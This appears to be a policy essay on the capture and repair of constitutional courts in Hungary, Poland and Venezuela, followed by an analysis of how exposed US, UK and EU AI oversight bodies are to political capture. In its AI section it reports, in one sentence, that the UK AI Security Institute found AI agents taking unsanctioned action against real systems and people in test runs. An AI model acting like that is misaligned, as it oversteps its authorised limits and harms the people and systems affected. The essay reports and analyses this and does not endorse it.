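The EU withheld money from Hungary under several sets of conditions. In 2022 it froze 55% of the commitments to three regional development programmes over corruption risks, and barred universities run by government-created trusts from new EU grants. It also withheld about €10 billion from its pandemic recovery fund, along with other regional funds, until Hungary met conditions on courts and corruption.

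This pressure led Hungary to reform the way its courts were run while Orbán was in power, and in December 2023 the Commission let it claim up to €10.2 billion. The reform did not loosen Fidesz's hold on the Constitutional Court.

Most of the remaining money became available only after Orbán lost. Estimates of the total differ. Wahl reports that Hungary's new government put the blocked funds at about €10.4 billion in May 2026, while Commission President Ursula von der Leyen offered €16.4 billion three days later in return for reforms. In September the Commission judged that Hungary had dealt with the problems behind the 2022 freeze, according to Xinhua's *EU Commission proposes unlocking 4.2 billion euros in frozen funds for Hungary* (2026). The EU lifted that freeze in October.

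Poland got its money much faster. In February 2024, eleven weeks after Tusk took office, the Commission cleared the way for up to €137 billion. Tusk's government had presented a plan for restoring independent courts but had not yet been able to enact it.

The legal scholars John Morijn and Kim Lane Scheppele think this was too early. In a May 2026 article that Wahl summarises, they argue that the EU should release money only when the required laws exist and officials are applying them. The dispute over the Tribunal got worse after the money arrived, which partly supports their view.

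But a longer freeze probably wouldn't have helped in Poland. Two presidents and a Tribunal aligned with Law and Justice were blocking reform, and a shortage of EU money would have hurt their opponents in government. A strict rule would have let the losers of the 2023 election keep the funds frozen by vetoing every reform.

The argument is stronger for Hungary, where Tisza can pass any law it wants. In August a minister said Hungary had met every condition for the €10 billion recovery payment and adopted more than 100 pieces of legislation, according to Xinhua's *Hungary meets conditions to unlock 10 bln euros in EU recovery funds* (2026). That shows the laws exist, which is only the first half of Morijn and Scheppele's test. In July the Commission had still found few prosecutions for high-level corruption. On 20 November it cleared only part of the payment, according to Euronews' *Commission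 partially clears Hungary’s €10bn cash on rule of law* (2026).

### Venezuela leaves

Venezuela used to accept the authority of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which applies the American Convention on Human Rights. In 2008 that court ruled in *Apitz Barbera and Others v. Venezuela* that the country had violated the rights of three judges it had dismissed, and ordered it to offer them equivalent posts. Within months the constitutional chamber of Venezuela's Supreme Tribunal declared the judgment unenforceable and asked the government to leave the convention.

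The next clash was over the comptroller's power to ban candidates. In *López Mendoza v. Venezuela* (2011), the Inter-American Court held that only a criminal conviction could justify barring Leopoldo López, an opposition politician, from office. The constitutional chamber refused to enforce that judgment too. López could campaign but could not be sure of taking office if he won. Venezuela gave notice in September 2012 that it was leaving the convention, and it left a year later. The comptroller went on banning candidates, including María Corina Machado.

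Since then, UN investigators and foreign election observers have kept publishing findings that the government could ignore. These findings have been useful mainly to people abroad, such as officials who decide Venezuelans' asylum claims. Even economic incentives had a limited effect. In October 2023 the United States eased its oil sanctions after the government agreed to terms for an election, but it reimposed many of them in April 2024 because the ban on Machado remained.

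### By what authority

A former Law and Justice prime minister called the judgment in C-448/23 a "usurpation" that aimed to deprive Poland of its sovereignty, according to Notes from Poland's *Polish constitutional tribunal violated European law, rules EU court* (2025). Polish voters cannot replace the judges in Luxembourg as they can their own parliament. McCarthy, of the Heritage Foundation, an American conservative think tank, similarly argues that the EU used Hungary's own funds to reshape its institutions and its policies on migration and the family.

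Dean Spielmann, an adviser to the EU court, answered in his opinion on the Polish case that no country has to join the EU, but one that joins freely must respect the "rules of the game". A more specific answer is that the EU court applied Polish rules to the three disputed judges, as the Polish Tribunal itself had interpreted them in December 2015, rather than imposing a foreign theory of how Poland should choose its judges.

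The argument that a country consented to the rules is weaker where the rules have expanded since it joined. In April 2026 the EU court found for the first time that a state had breached the treaty's list of basic values, in a case about a Hungarian law that restricted minors' access to portrayals of homosexuality. The court said that only manifest and particularly serious breaches would count, but it will decide which ones qualify. This gives critics a reasonable case for narrow rulings, though it does little to help a government that has disabled the domestic court where its citizens could have complained.

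### Who guards the outside guardian

Ezio Perillo, a reader commenting on Sadurski's Verfassungsblog article, asked who watches the watchmen when two courts deny each other's legitimacy. A higher court abroad also depends on the people who appoint its judges and fund it.

Each EU government nominates one judge to the Court of Justice, so a party that controls one government gets one seat in 27. It would take 14 like-minded governments to choose a majority. This is much better protection than any of the captured courts had. The judges' terms protect them less, because EU judges serve six years and depend on governments for reappointment. The court reduces this risk by keeping its judges' votes secret. At the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, judges serve a single nine-year term, and an assembly of national legislators chooses each one from three candidates whom the judge's own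 government proposes.

Governments can also withhold money to put pressure on outside bodies. Russia stopped paying its share of the Council of Europe's budget in 2017 because the council's parliamentary assembly had suspended Russian delegates' voting rights over the annexation of Crimea. The assembly restored those rights in 2019, and Russia resumed payment.

The Commission, which controls much of the EU's money, also needs the cooperation of the governments it disciplines. It let Hungary claim the €10.2 billion one day before a summit at which Orbán could have blocked membership talks with Ukraine. The Commission said Hungary had met the conditions, but critics suspected it had released the money in exchange for Orbán's cooperation.

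Finally, a state can leave the treaty or union that constrains it. Venezuela's government lost very little by leaving the American Convention on Human Rights. Hungary would have lost its EU funds and its place in the single market if it had left the EU, which helps to explain why Orbán spent years fighting the EU's courts and funders from inside the union.

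## Taking a captured court back

European judges could rule that Poland's Constitutional Tribunal was not an independent court, but only the Polish parliament could choose its members. Opponents of the parties that had captured the courts came to power in Poland in 2023 and in Hungary in 2026. Both new governments inherited judges with long terms and strong protection from dismissal.

A new government that follows the rules has to leave its predecessor's judges in place, and they can strike down the laws meant to reform their court. Poland's Tribunal struck down one such bill after President Duda sent it there. If the government breaks the rules instead, it repeats what its predecessor did, and a later majority can cite its example. Hungary's new government could avoid part of the problem by amending the constitution. Poland's government could not amend its constitution, and it also needed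 the cooperation of a hostile president. In Venezuela the old ruling party never lost power, so changes to the top court depend on what it will concede under pressure from abroad.

### When a government may remove protected judges

In June 2026 the Hungarian Helsinki Committee, which had opposed Fidesz's changes to the courts, published criteria for replacing the officials Fidesz left behind. It argues that the law makes judges hard to dismiss so that they can check the government without fear. If judges use that security to shield a government from checks, the Committee says, the protection no longer serves its purpose and the state may set it aside as an exception.

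Any government could say this about judges it dislikes, so the group attaches conditions:

- The government must show a compelling need that no milder measure could meet.
- It must explain what the officials did to weaken the rule of law and why nobody can expect them to act independently in future. Ties to a rival party are not enough.
- Parliament must debate the change openly and involve lawyers, civic groups and the wider public.
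- An independent body must be able to review a removal based on an official's conduct.
- Parliament must choose the successors under better rules than the ones that allowed the capture.

The group relaxes the demand for review when a judge was not lawfully appointed. Parliament may then be able to correct the appointment by statute, without an appeal. If the complaint is about how a judge behaved in office, the judge should get an individual hearing.

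Two 2023 rulings by the European Court of Human Rights roughly follow this line. The court accepted an Armenian constitutional amendment that ended the terms of sitting constitutional judges, because the reform aimed to make Armenia's constitutional court more independent. But it ruled against Ukraine, whose parliament had dismissed constitutional judges for widening the president's powers. While it agreed that bad-faith rulings can justify dismissal, it found that Ukraine had not given each judge a fair individual procedure.

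In 2024 the Venice Commission gave Poland two answers that are hard to reconcile. In June it accepted a bill to end early the terms of the judges whom parliament had put on the National Council of the Judiciary, because restoring the council's independence was urgent. In December it rejected a plan to replace the whole Constitutional Tribunal. It reasoned that twelve of the fifteen judges had taken office regularly, and that if parliament could remove them all, judges would face the same threat whenever a party won enough seats to amend the constitution. Kim Lane Scheppele attacked this opinion in "Blinded by Legality".

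The Hungarian Helsinki Committee suggests that the difference arises because Law and Justice had rewritten the rules for choosing the council's members, but not those for electing Tribunal judges. On this reasoning, Hungary's Constitutional Court resembles the Polish council, since Fidesz rewrote the nominating procedure in 2010 before it chose any judges. This supports replacing most of the Hungarian bench, though less strongly for the four judges who had also won votes from part of the opposition.

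### Hungary: ending terms by constitutional amendment

On election night, 12 April 2026, Péter Magyar called on eight senior officials to resign, including President Tamás Sulyok and the heads of the Constitutional Court, the Supreme Court and the audit office. Magyar gave them until 31 May, but none left. A request for the Constitutional Court to rule on the dispute failed when judges withdrew from the case.

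Parliament then used its two-thirds majority to pass the seventeenth amendment to the constitution on 13 July, nine weeks after the government took office. According to Wahl's summary, the amendment ended Sulyok's term immediately. It also restored the age limit of 70 for constitutional judges, so four of them lost their seats on 1 September. The court got back the jurisdiction that Fidesz had taken away. Parliament also reduced the number of laws that need a two-thirds vote, which limits how far Tisza can bind its successors.

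Supporters of removing President Sulyok argued that he had failed to veto unconstitutional laws passed by Fidesz, and that he might now block the repairs, as Poland's presidents had done.

Sulyok replied that he would cooperate with the new government. The Hungarian philosopher János Kis thought this made matters worse, because a president who signs whatever the majority sends him does not check its power. Kis has a point, but his argument leaves Sulyok no way to keep the job, since he would have been a threat if he had obstructed Tisza and is unfit because he offered to cooperate. Only his record under Fidesz can justify removing him, and judging him on that record calls for a hearing.

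Under the existing rules, the Constitutional Court decides whether a president is unworthy of office, which was a problem because Fidesz had filled that court. Kis proposed a one-off constitutional provision that would name the officials concerned and then lapse. This would at least remove them openly, whereas Fidesz disguised its dismissal of András Baka from the Supreme Court in 2012 as a reorganisation.

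On 11 August parliament elected Baka as Hungary's president, with 140 votes. Fidesz and its Christian Democrat ally boycotted the vote. Baka, a judge, had lost a post early through a change to the constitution, as had the president he replaced.

Parliament could have made much bigger changes to the court. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee discussed cutting it from 15 seats to 11 and ending every judge's term after a transition, or abolishing it and moving its work to the Supreme Court. Baka had suggested ending all the terms but letting judges who met new criteria stand again. Half of the new judges, chosen by lot, would serve half terms so that the seats would not all become vacant at once again.

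The age limit was milder than any of these. The Hungarian legal scholar Pál Sonnevend worked out its effect in advance, as the Hungarian Helsinki Committee relays:

| Judges after the age limit | Seats |
|---|---|
| Chosen by the Fidesz majority alone | 7 |
| Chosen by Fidesz with some opposition votes | 4 |
| New judges | 4 |

Tisza therefore did not gain a majority on the court and would need four more seats to get one. But the judges Fidesz chose alone no longer have a majority either. The four new judges and the four who had some opposition support form a majority of eight out of fifteen if they vote together.

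Sonnevend does not consider this court packing. Western European constitutional courts commonly have such a limit, and Fidesz had abolished Hungary's to benefit its own judges. David Kosař suggested a similar technique for András Varga, the head of the Supreme Court. He proposed restoring the six-year term that had applied before Fidesz removed Baka and ending Varga's exemption from the retirement age, which would have ended Varga's term in October 2026. Restoring an old general rule is less arbitrary than writing a new one for a particular person.

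It still has problems, because the four judges who left had probably all taken office when there was no age limit, and could reasonably have expected to serve their full terms. Any judge elected before the limit was removed in December 2013 would have finished a twelve-year term by the end of 2025. The four got seven weeks' notice, and in 2012 the EU's Court of Justice had condemned Fidesz's lower retirement age for ordinary judges largely because it was so abrupt.

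An age limit also removes the oldest judges, who are not necessarily the most partisan. The change was easier to carry out because it avoided an argument about anyone's conduct, but it leaves a judge with a poor record in place if he is only 60. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee noted that no European body had yet decided whether a government may use an age limit to correct earlier manipulation.

The Constitutional Court refused to review the amendment. It had little choice, since in 2013 Fidesz had limited the court's review of amendments to whether parliament followed the right procedure.

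Tisza then chose the new judges alone, as Fidesz had done. This was the weakest part of the Hungarian repair, because the Hungarian Helsinki Committee had said no one should be removed unless the selection rules were improved. It had suggested either returning to a nominating committee on which every party has equal weight or requiring four fifths of parliament to elect a judge. Under the four-fifths rule, Tisza would have needed 160 of the 199 votes, including 19 from other parties.

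To prevent deadlock, the proposal would have let the threshold fall to two thirds after two failed rounds. With 141 seats, Tisza could have waited for the third round and elected whomever it wanted. The equal committee would have constrained Tisza more, because a candidate would have needed support from other parties to reach a vote.

### Poland: waiting for vacancies, then taking the building

Tusk's government first tried legislation. Justice Minister Adam Bodnar, a former ombudsman, drafted a reform that would have made politicians wait before joining the Tribunal. According to Review of Democracy, Karol Nawrocki's victory in the 2025 presidential election ended this approach because he could veto any bill. Waldemar Żurek, a former judge, replaced Bodnar, and the government became more confrontational.

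In the meantime it ignored the Tribunal. It refused to publish the Tribunal's rulings, 85 of them by November 2026, and left vacant seats unfilled until March 2026. According to Szczerbiak, it considered the whole body "contaminated" because three judges had taken seats that were already lawfully filled and the Tribunal's last two presidents owed their posts to flawed procedures.

That argument was weak at first, because most of the judges had taken office in the regular way and many cases could have gone to panels without a disputed judge. It became stronger in December 2025, when the EU court found that the Tribunal as a whole was not independent. But by then the government had been withholding rulings for two years.

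Meanwhile, judges' nine-year terms were expiring, which created vacancies without any dismissals. The Sejm began to fill them in March 2026, and by September, less than three years after Tusk took office, it had elected eight judges, a majority of the fifteen. If all eight had taken up their posts, the government could have won back the Tribunal by following the rules.

Nawrocki stopped this by swearing in only three of them. He objected to how the Sejm had chosen the other five or to their qualifications. One was Maciej Berek, a former minister and close ally of Tusk. The government called him more an expert than a politician, but Bodnar's reform would have made a candidate like him wait.

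The five judges held their own ceremonies in parliament before a notary and sent their oaths to the president's office. The Tribunal's president, Bogdan Święczkowski, would not let them work. In September the authorities charged Tribunal staff over this (Notes from Poland, *Polish constitutional court officials charged with preventing entry of new judges*, 2026).

On Friday 30 October one of the five, Anna Korwin-Piotrowska, declared that she was taking charge as the longest-serving judge. She suspended Święczkowski and his deputy, Bartłomiej Sochański, for a month. Święczkowski's supporters cut through the Tribunal's fence with a power tool, and police kept him out, according to Notes from Poland's *Chaos at Poland's constitutional court* (2026). Nawrocki, who was flying to Senegal, had his plane turn round. He entered the building that night and scuffled with Korwin-Piotrowska.

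She later explained that the judges had picked a time when Święczkowski was out of Warsaw and Nawrocki was leaving the country because the "social costs" would be lowest (Rzeczpospolita, *Kulisy wydarzeń w TK. „Wybraliśmy termin, który będzie najmniej dotkliwy”*, 2026). The timing may well have prevented a worse confrontation, but it also meant that the two people most likely to object were not there.

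### Eight out of how many?

On 3 November Korwin-Piotrowska convened the Tribunal's general assembly, the meeting of all its judges. Two thirds of the judges must attend for an assembly to be valid, but only the eight elected in 2026 came. Notes from Poland's *Disputed Polish constitutional court holds first meeting after takeover by government-backed judges* (2026) points out that two thirds would normally mean ten. Whether eight were enough depends on who counts as a judge.

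| Judges who count | Total | Two thirds | Present | Valid? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All fifteen | 15 | 10 | 8 | No |
| All except Święczkowski and Sochański | 13 | 9 | 8 | No |
| All except those two and the last judge in a seat disputed since 2015 | 12 | 8 | 8 | Yes |
| Only judges who took their oath before the president | 10 | 7 | 3 | No |

The group reached exactly two thirds only because all three judges were left out of the count. If just one exclusion was unlawful, thirteen judges were eligible and the meeting was one short of two thirds.

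The case for leaving the judge in the disputed seat out of the quorum count is fairly good, because the Tribunal had ruled in December 2015 that the seat belonged to someone else. Leaving out Święczkowski and Sochański is harder to defend, because a quorum protects no one if a majority can suspend its opponents and then recalculate it. Korwin-Piotrowska had suspended the two four days earlier, so they did not count. Their exclusion made the assembly possible, and it then moved ahead with disciplinary proceedings against Święczkowski.

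Under a strict reading, neither side could have held a valid assembly on its own, so the two would have had to deal with each other. The eight new judges needed two more to reach ten. Święczkowski and the six other older judges needed three, the number of new judges Nawrocki had sworn in.

### Rival courts and the position in December

The Supreme Court annulled the one-month suspensions. Korwin-Piotrowska answered that the Supreme Court had no jurisdiction and sent the matter to a disciplinary panel of the Tribunal's own judges, according to Gazeta.pl's *Zawieszenie Święczkowskiego i Sochańskiego. Sprawą zajmie się sąd dyscyplinarny*.

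On 18 November the Supreme Court went further and resolved that a Tribunal ruling is valid only if every judge on the panel took the oath in the president's presence, and that rulings take effect even if the government does not publish them. Under this resolution, ten of the fifteen judges can decide cases, and the 85 unpublished rulings may already be law. Żurek replied that the resolution was invalid because unlawfully appointed judges had issued it (Notes from Poland, *Polish Supreme Court rejects government’s position on Constitutional Tribunal*, 2026).

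Tusk's side cannot easily dismiss the Supreme Court's view on publication on its merits. In 2016, when Law and Justice was withholding rulings from publication, an earlier Supreme Court adopted a resolution taking the same view, and Law and Justice's opponents welcomed it.

Also on 18 November, the Tribunal under its new leadership lifted Święczkowski's immunity so that he could face criminal charges (Notes from Poland's *Polish constitutional court strips chief justice of immunity to face criminal charges* (2026)). Eight days later the disciplinary panel suspended him for twelve months because he had kept five elected judges from deciding cases and ignored the order from Strasbourg not to hinder the new judges (Federalna's *Predsjednik Ustavnog suda Poljske suspendovan na 12 mjeseci zbog spora u pravosuđu* (2026)).

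Both reasons are serious, but the panel was poorly placed to judge them. Two of its three members, Krystian Markiewicz and Maciej Taborowski, were among the five judges he had excluded. His lawyers asked for all three to step aside and argued that the chair, Magdalena Bentkowska, would be judging her own case. The judge chosen by lot as disciplinary prosecutor, the former Law and Justice politician Stanisław Piotrowicz, did not turn up (Rzeczpospolita's *Zawieszenie Święczkowskiego. TK zarządził przerwę w czynnościach służbowych na 12 miesięcy* (2026)).

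Assigning judges by lot did not always favour the new leadership. The draw put two judges from the previous era on the three-member panel for Sochański's case, but one took leave and the hearing did not go ahead.

By 4 December the eight judges were preparing to hear cases. They resolved that the Tribunal's president should assign cases to judges in alphabetical order and give written reasons for any exception. Julia Przyłębska had used her control over assignments to run the Tribunal on behalf of the Law and Justice party before the party had a majority on it, and a fixed order would make that harder to repeat.

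The two sides disagreed about how many cases were waiting. Rzeczpospolita's *Tysiące spraw czekają w TK. Ośmioro sędziów zdecydowało o ważnych zmianach* (2026) reports that Korwin-Piotrowska counted 1,171. Święczkowski, who still called himself president of the Tribunal, said that only about 300 were really undecided and that the rest were at a preliminary stage.

People with a case before the Tribunal now face institutions that disagree about which of its rulings are valid. The government accepts the eight new judges but rejects the Tribunal's older rulings. The president and the Supreme Court accept those rulings, but not those of any panel that includes one of the five. A judge in an ordinary court who has to apply a ruling must choose which position to follow, and Szczerbiak warns that the choice may come to depend on political allegiance.

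### Venezuela: concessions from the people who captured the court

Delcy Rodríguez and the ruling party still hold power in Venezuela, so no new government has had to decide what to do with the Supreme Tribunal. The changes made there since Maduro's removal are concessions by the existing government.

In May 2026 the National Assembly raised the number of justices from 20 back to 32. That alone could not undo the capture. By Héctor Antolínez's count, 16 of the 20 justices the Assembly appointed in 2022 had visible ties to the ruling party. If all 16 were still on the court and independent lawyers took all 12 new seats, the court would split 16 to 16. The government could also lose its majority on the full court but keep control of the constitutional chamber, which has only a handful of members and decides the most important cases. If the ruling party filled the new seats with its allies,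 the enlargement would strengthen its hold on the court.

Replacing the whole court would do more. An agreement to do so provides for a nominating committee that includes members of civil society. How much the replacement changes depends on who picks those members, how many votes a justice needs in the Assembly, and what happens if no candidate gets enough.

Venezuela's election council shows why such details matter. Civil society takes part in nominations there too, but the Tribunal repeatedly filled the seats itself. Talks in 2021 produced a more balanced council, which lasted only about two years.

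A negotiated settlement has one advantage over what happened in Warsaw, since both sides may recognise the resulting court. But the government can make concessions slowly while it stays in office, and the same judges can still interpret whatever it signs.

### Can breaking a rule restore the rule of law?

Defenders of the Polish takeover call it transitional justice, meaning the exceptional measures a country uses to deal with a former regime's abuses. As Szczerbiak sets out their case, Law and Justice had broken the constitution to pack the Tribunal, and Święczkowski was using the result to keep out judges whom a lawful majority had elected. They argue that waiting for his permission would have let the original breach determine who sat on the Tribunal. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee similarly argues that ruling out every exceptional measure in Hungary helps preserve the system that caused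 the damage.

Nawrocki called the events of 30 October a violation of the constitutional order and a forcible takeover of a state body. He and the Law and Justice party say the constitution requires judges to take their oath "before the President", and that the government cannot choose which rulings to obey. They also partly blame the government for the vacancies, because it failed to fill them on time.

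That last complaint is fair. The others are weaker because Law and Justice's President Duda refused to swear in three lawfully elected judges in 2015. The party treats the president's role in the oath as a power to reject judges, but no Polish court recognised such a power before the party controlled the Tribunal.

The Polish constitutional lawyer Mateusz Radajewski raises a more difficult objection in Rzeczpospolita's *Co jeśli inny sędzia zarządzi przerwę w czynnościach Anny Korwin-Piotrowskiej?* (2026). He argues that the law gives no one the power to suspend the Tribunal's president in this way, so Święczkowski still holds the post. The article's title translates roughly as "What if another judge suspends Anna Korwin-Piotrowska?" Nothing in her reasoning would obviously prevent that. Any judge who could claim seniority, and who had a friendly government and enough police, could do the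 same to her.

The defenders' best answer is that two European courts had ruled against the Tribunal, and one of them, in Strasbourg, had ordered Poland to let the new judges in, while no outside court had endorsed what Law and Justice did in 2015. This difference is real and useful, because a government can't simply award itself such a ruling. But the Strasbourg order did not call for some of the steps that followed, including suspending the court's president and shrinking the quorum.

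What the government wants from the Tribunal matters too. Rzeczpospolita quotes Tusk as saying that the Tribunal should speak on abortion because the president had vetoed even a return to the old compromise. A columnist at the newspaper complained that the government had begun to treat the Tribunal as another stage of the legislative process. Many Poles would welcome a ruling that replaced the 2020 judgment, which came from a captured court. But Law and Justice's supporters had also gone to friendly judges for an abortion rule they could not get through parliament.

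Measured against the Hungarian Helsinki Committee's conditions, the three removals come out differently:

| Condition | Hungary's president | Hungary's four judges | The head of Poland's Tribunal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compelling need | Arguable; he had promised to cooperate | Fairly strong; Fidesz had rewritten the rules and filled the court | Strong; he kept elected judges out despite an order from Strasbourg |
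| Reasons based on the person's record | Yes, his failure to check Fidesz | No, only age | Yes |
| Open and careful procedure | A public vote, but a fast one | The same vote | No; one judge's order on a Friday afternoon |
| Independent review | None | None; the court refused | A panel that included judges he had excluded |
| Better rules for successors | No; Tisza alone elected Baka | Partly; shorter terms, but Tisza chose the judges alone | Partly; fixed case assignment, but a simple majority still elects judges |

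Most of these conditions do not yet apply to Venezuela. The condition about successors does, and an agreement on nominations could meet it, at least formally.

Hungary followed the law more closely than Poland did, mainly because Tisza had the votes to change any rule that blocked it. Fidesz had those votes too, so legality alone is weak evidence that the court has been repaired. The shorter terms, the age limit and the judges' right to choose their own president make it harder for Tisza to keep control of the court after it loses power. The way Tisza filled the empty seats does not make this harder, but it could still correct that by giving other parties a real say in filling the next vacancy.

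Poland had stronger grounds for acting against the person it removed, but its legal basis for the removal was weaker. If Law and Justice wins the parliamentary election due in 2027, it will face a Tribunal with five judges it does not recognise and a Supreme Court resolution that treats their rulings as invalid. It will also have a recent example of how to change the court's leadership in an afternoon.

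## Who controls the AI oversight bodies that exist or are proposed

Most AI oversight bodies could be captured much more easily than Poland's Constitutional Tribunal, which has fixed terms, a quorum and a constitution to protect it. Most are offices inside a government department and have no protected posts. Both developers and governments have reasons to capture them. Developers have an interest in a lenient regulator, while a government may want the regulator to be lenient with a company it favours or harsh with one it dislikes. How exposed a body is to capture depends on who appoints and dismisses its leaders, who funds it, who can change its powers, and whether it can compel anyone to do anything.

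### Three offices inside governments

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests advanced models for the federal government. It is an office of the Commerce Department and works with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on a voluntary basis, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*. Under President Joe Biden it was called the AI Safety Institute, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026). Because no statute establishes the office, the Trump administration was able to rename it without asking Congress.

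Much of US federal policy on AI is just as easy to change. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) points out that the country has no comprehensive AI statute and relies heavily on executive policy and older agency powers. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI safety in January 2025.

The UK government set up its AI Security Institute (AISI) inside its technology department, without an act of Parliament. In July 2026 AISI reported nineteen cases, across ten test runs, of AI agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems and people, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026). But the institute has no legal power to make a developer hand over a model or withhold one from release. The UK relies on sector regulators for binding rules.

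The EU AI Office has a firmer legal basis. It is part of the European Commission, which staffs and organises it, but its main powers come from the EU's AI Act. Under the Act, the Commission can demand information from developers of general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks. It can also test the models, fine the developers and have a model restricted or recalled. Prabhakar and colleagues say the Office shares enforcement of the Act with the rest of the Commission and with national authorities.

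| | CAISI (US) | AISI (UK) | AI Office (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and dismisses its leaders | The Commerce Department | The UK government | The European Commission |
| Who pays | Congress, through the department's budget | Parliament, through the department's budget | The EU budget |
| Who can change its powers | The department or the president | Ministers | The European Parliament and member governments, by amending the AI Act |
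| Can it compel developers? | No | No | Yes, through the Commission |

No single government can dismiss the head of the AI Office or rewrite the AI Act. This protects the Office better than its American and British counterparts, but it is still part of the Commission, a political executive. Critics suspected the Commission of releasing Hungary's money in exchange for Orbán's cooperation, and it might similarly weigh a fine on an American developer against something it wants from Washington. The analyst Anton Leicht, whose argument Schwab and colleagues summarise, considers enforcement against the leading developers politically fragile. The EU can also amend the Act fairly quickly, as it did when a 2026 regulation changed the timetable for several duties on high-risk systems.

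### Compulsion by order

The US government can stop a model even though CAISI lacks the power to do so. The Commerce Department stopped Anthropic's Fable by imposing export controls on it because of a security vulnerability. LawAI, a legal research group, says this in practice forced Anthropic to withdraw the model from public access. It takes no position on whether the decision was wise, but describes the result as a licensing regime that the White House introduced abruptly and without new legislation.

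In early October 2026, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", having met the heads of the largest AI companies the week before (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and its members include Vice-President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). The force has since given developers of the most advanced models until 31 December to hire external safety auditors (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026).

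The president has controlled this body from the start, so nobody needs to capture it. Trump can dismiss Clayton and Bessent at will. He cannot dismiss the vice-president, who is elected, but he can remove him from the body.

Working this way lets the government act quickly. It may need to respond to a dangerous model within days, and Congress has debated AI legislation for months without passing any. But a president could use the same powers against a company for political reasons. Without a statute defining when a model is too dangerous to release, the company would find it hard to show that the motive was political.

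### *Slaughter* and the Federal Reserve exception

Congress has traditionally tried to prevent this kind of pressure by creating commissions. Their members serve fixed terms, and the president can dismiss them only for a stated cause. The Supreme Court upheld such limits on dismissal in 1935 in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, after Franklin Roosevelt fired a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. The Court reasoned then that the commission's work was mostly "quasi-judicial and quasi-legislative", so the president did not need to control it.

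*Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) concerned the same agency. In March 2025 Trump dismissed its two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. The statute allowed dismissal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Trump alleged none of these and told the commissioners their service did not fit his administration's priorities. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled for him, six to three, and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*.

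Chief Justice John Roberts argued that the constitution gives the executive power to one president so that voters know whom to blame. Other officials use that power on the president's behalf. If the president cannot dismiss them, Roberts reasoned, voters will hold the president responsible for decisions that he could not control. In 1789 James Madison described a chain in which officials depend on the president, and the president on the community. Roberts also doubted that officials protected from dismissal are independent, because they may become more subservient to Congress. He thought Slaughter's position had no limit, since it would let Congress put most of the Justice Department beyond the president's control.

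Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, replied in dissent that no clause of the constitution addresses the president's power to remove officials, and that the founders' views on it varied more than the majority admitted. Congress had been creating independent commissions since 1887. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) adds that the dissenters expected "chaos" in the lower courts because the majority left so many questions open. In a summary she read from the bench, an unusual step, Sotomayor described the result as "a President who emerges with far greater power than ever before", according to FedManager's *Supreme Court Narrows 90-Year-Old Limits on Presidential Removal Power*.

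The dissenters also suggested that Congress might not have given these agencies so much power if it had known that presidents would control them. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who voted with the majority, agreed on this point. He added that Congress may now need a veto-proof majority to take the power back, because a president would probably veto any attempt.

The majority's argument has some force for AI. If a regulator approves a model that later causes a disaster, a president who had no power over the regulator can disclaim responsibility. The argument is weaker when the president is one of the people who need checking. A president could dismiss a commissioner for refusing to approve a model developed by the president's friend. Voters would have to find out the reason for the dismissal, then wait for an election to respond.

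On the same day, the Court kept removal protection for the governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Trump had tried to dismiss one of them, Lisa Cook, over allegations that she had committed mortgage fraud before taking office. The Court held, five to four, that a president must give a governor notice and a hearing before a dismissal takes effect (Congressional Research Service, *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors*, 2026). Cook stayed in office while her case continued. Roberts wrote both majority opinions (Bomboy, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, 2026).

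The Court bases the Federal Reserve's exception on its place in the tradition of the national banks of the early republic. The law firm Jones Day (2026) describes the protection as narrow. Congress could give an AI commission the same structure as the Federal Reserve, but the exception would probably not apply because the commission would lack that history.

### What is left for a US AI commission

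The Court did not fully define executive power, but it held that an agency exercises it when it carries out a congressional mandate against private parties, for example by writing binding rules, deciding cases itself or suing in federal court. A commission that licensed models or fined developers would do most of these things, so a president could probably dismiss its members at will. Congress might still be able to protect the members of a commission that only tested models and published the results. It may therefore have to choose between an AI body that can compel developers and one whose members have secure posts.

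According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress still has some tools. It can require Senate confirmation of appointees, set a quorum, or make a commission decide by supermajority so that at least one member from the other party has to agree.

These tools protect a commission less well when the president can dismiss its members. Suppose an AI commission has five members, three of them from the president's party, and needs four votes to license a model. The president's side then needs one opposition vote. If the president dismisses both opposition members, as Trump did at the FTC, the three remaining commissioners are too few to license anything. This disables the commission without capturing it, as Poland's government did to the Tribunal with its quorum rule.

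Developers would gain from this if they may release a model unless the commission objects, because nobody could object. If a model instead needs a licence before release, new models would have to wait.

Some officials who run an AI body might keep more protection against dismissal. *Slaughter* did not settle whether a president can directly dismiss "inferior officers", who work under a department head, or whether Congress can still limit their removal. A CAISI director appointed by the commerce secretary could be an inferior officer, as could some government evaluators. Jones Day expects presidents to argue that the ruling also covers inferior officers and civil servants.

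### The bills before Congress

The main bills all rely on the Commerce Department, whose secretary the president nominates and can dismiss. None would create an independent commission. *Slaughter* therefore has little effect on these bills, though it makes an independent commission a much less attractive alternative.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the first version as a discussion draft in June 2026. It would have written CAISI into law, required the Commerce Department to appoint CAISI's director, and given the center $300 million over three years. Large developers would have had to hire licensed auditors every six months and give them access to records, staff and systems. Penalties could have reached $1 million per violation per day. The industry group NetChoice generally supported the effort but worried that the audits would put trade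 secrets at risk.
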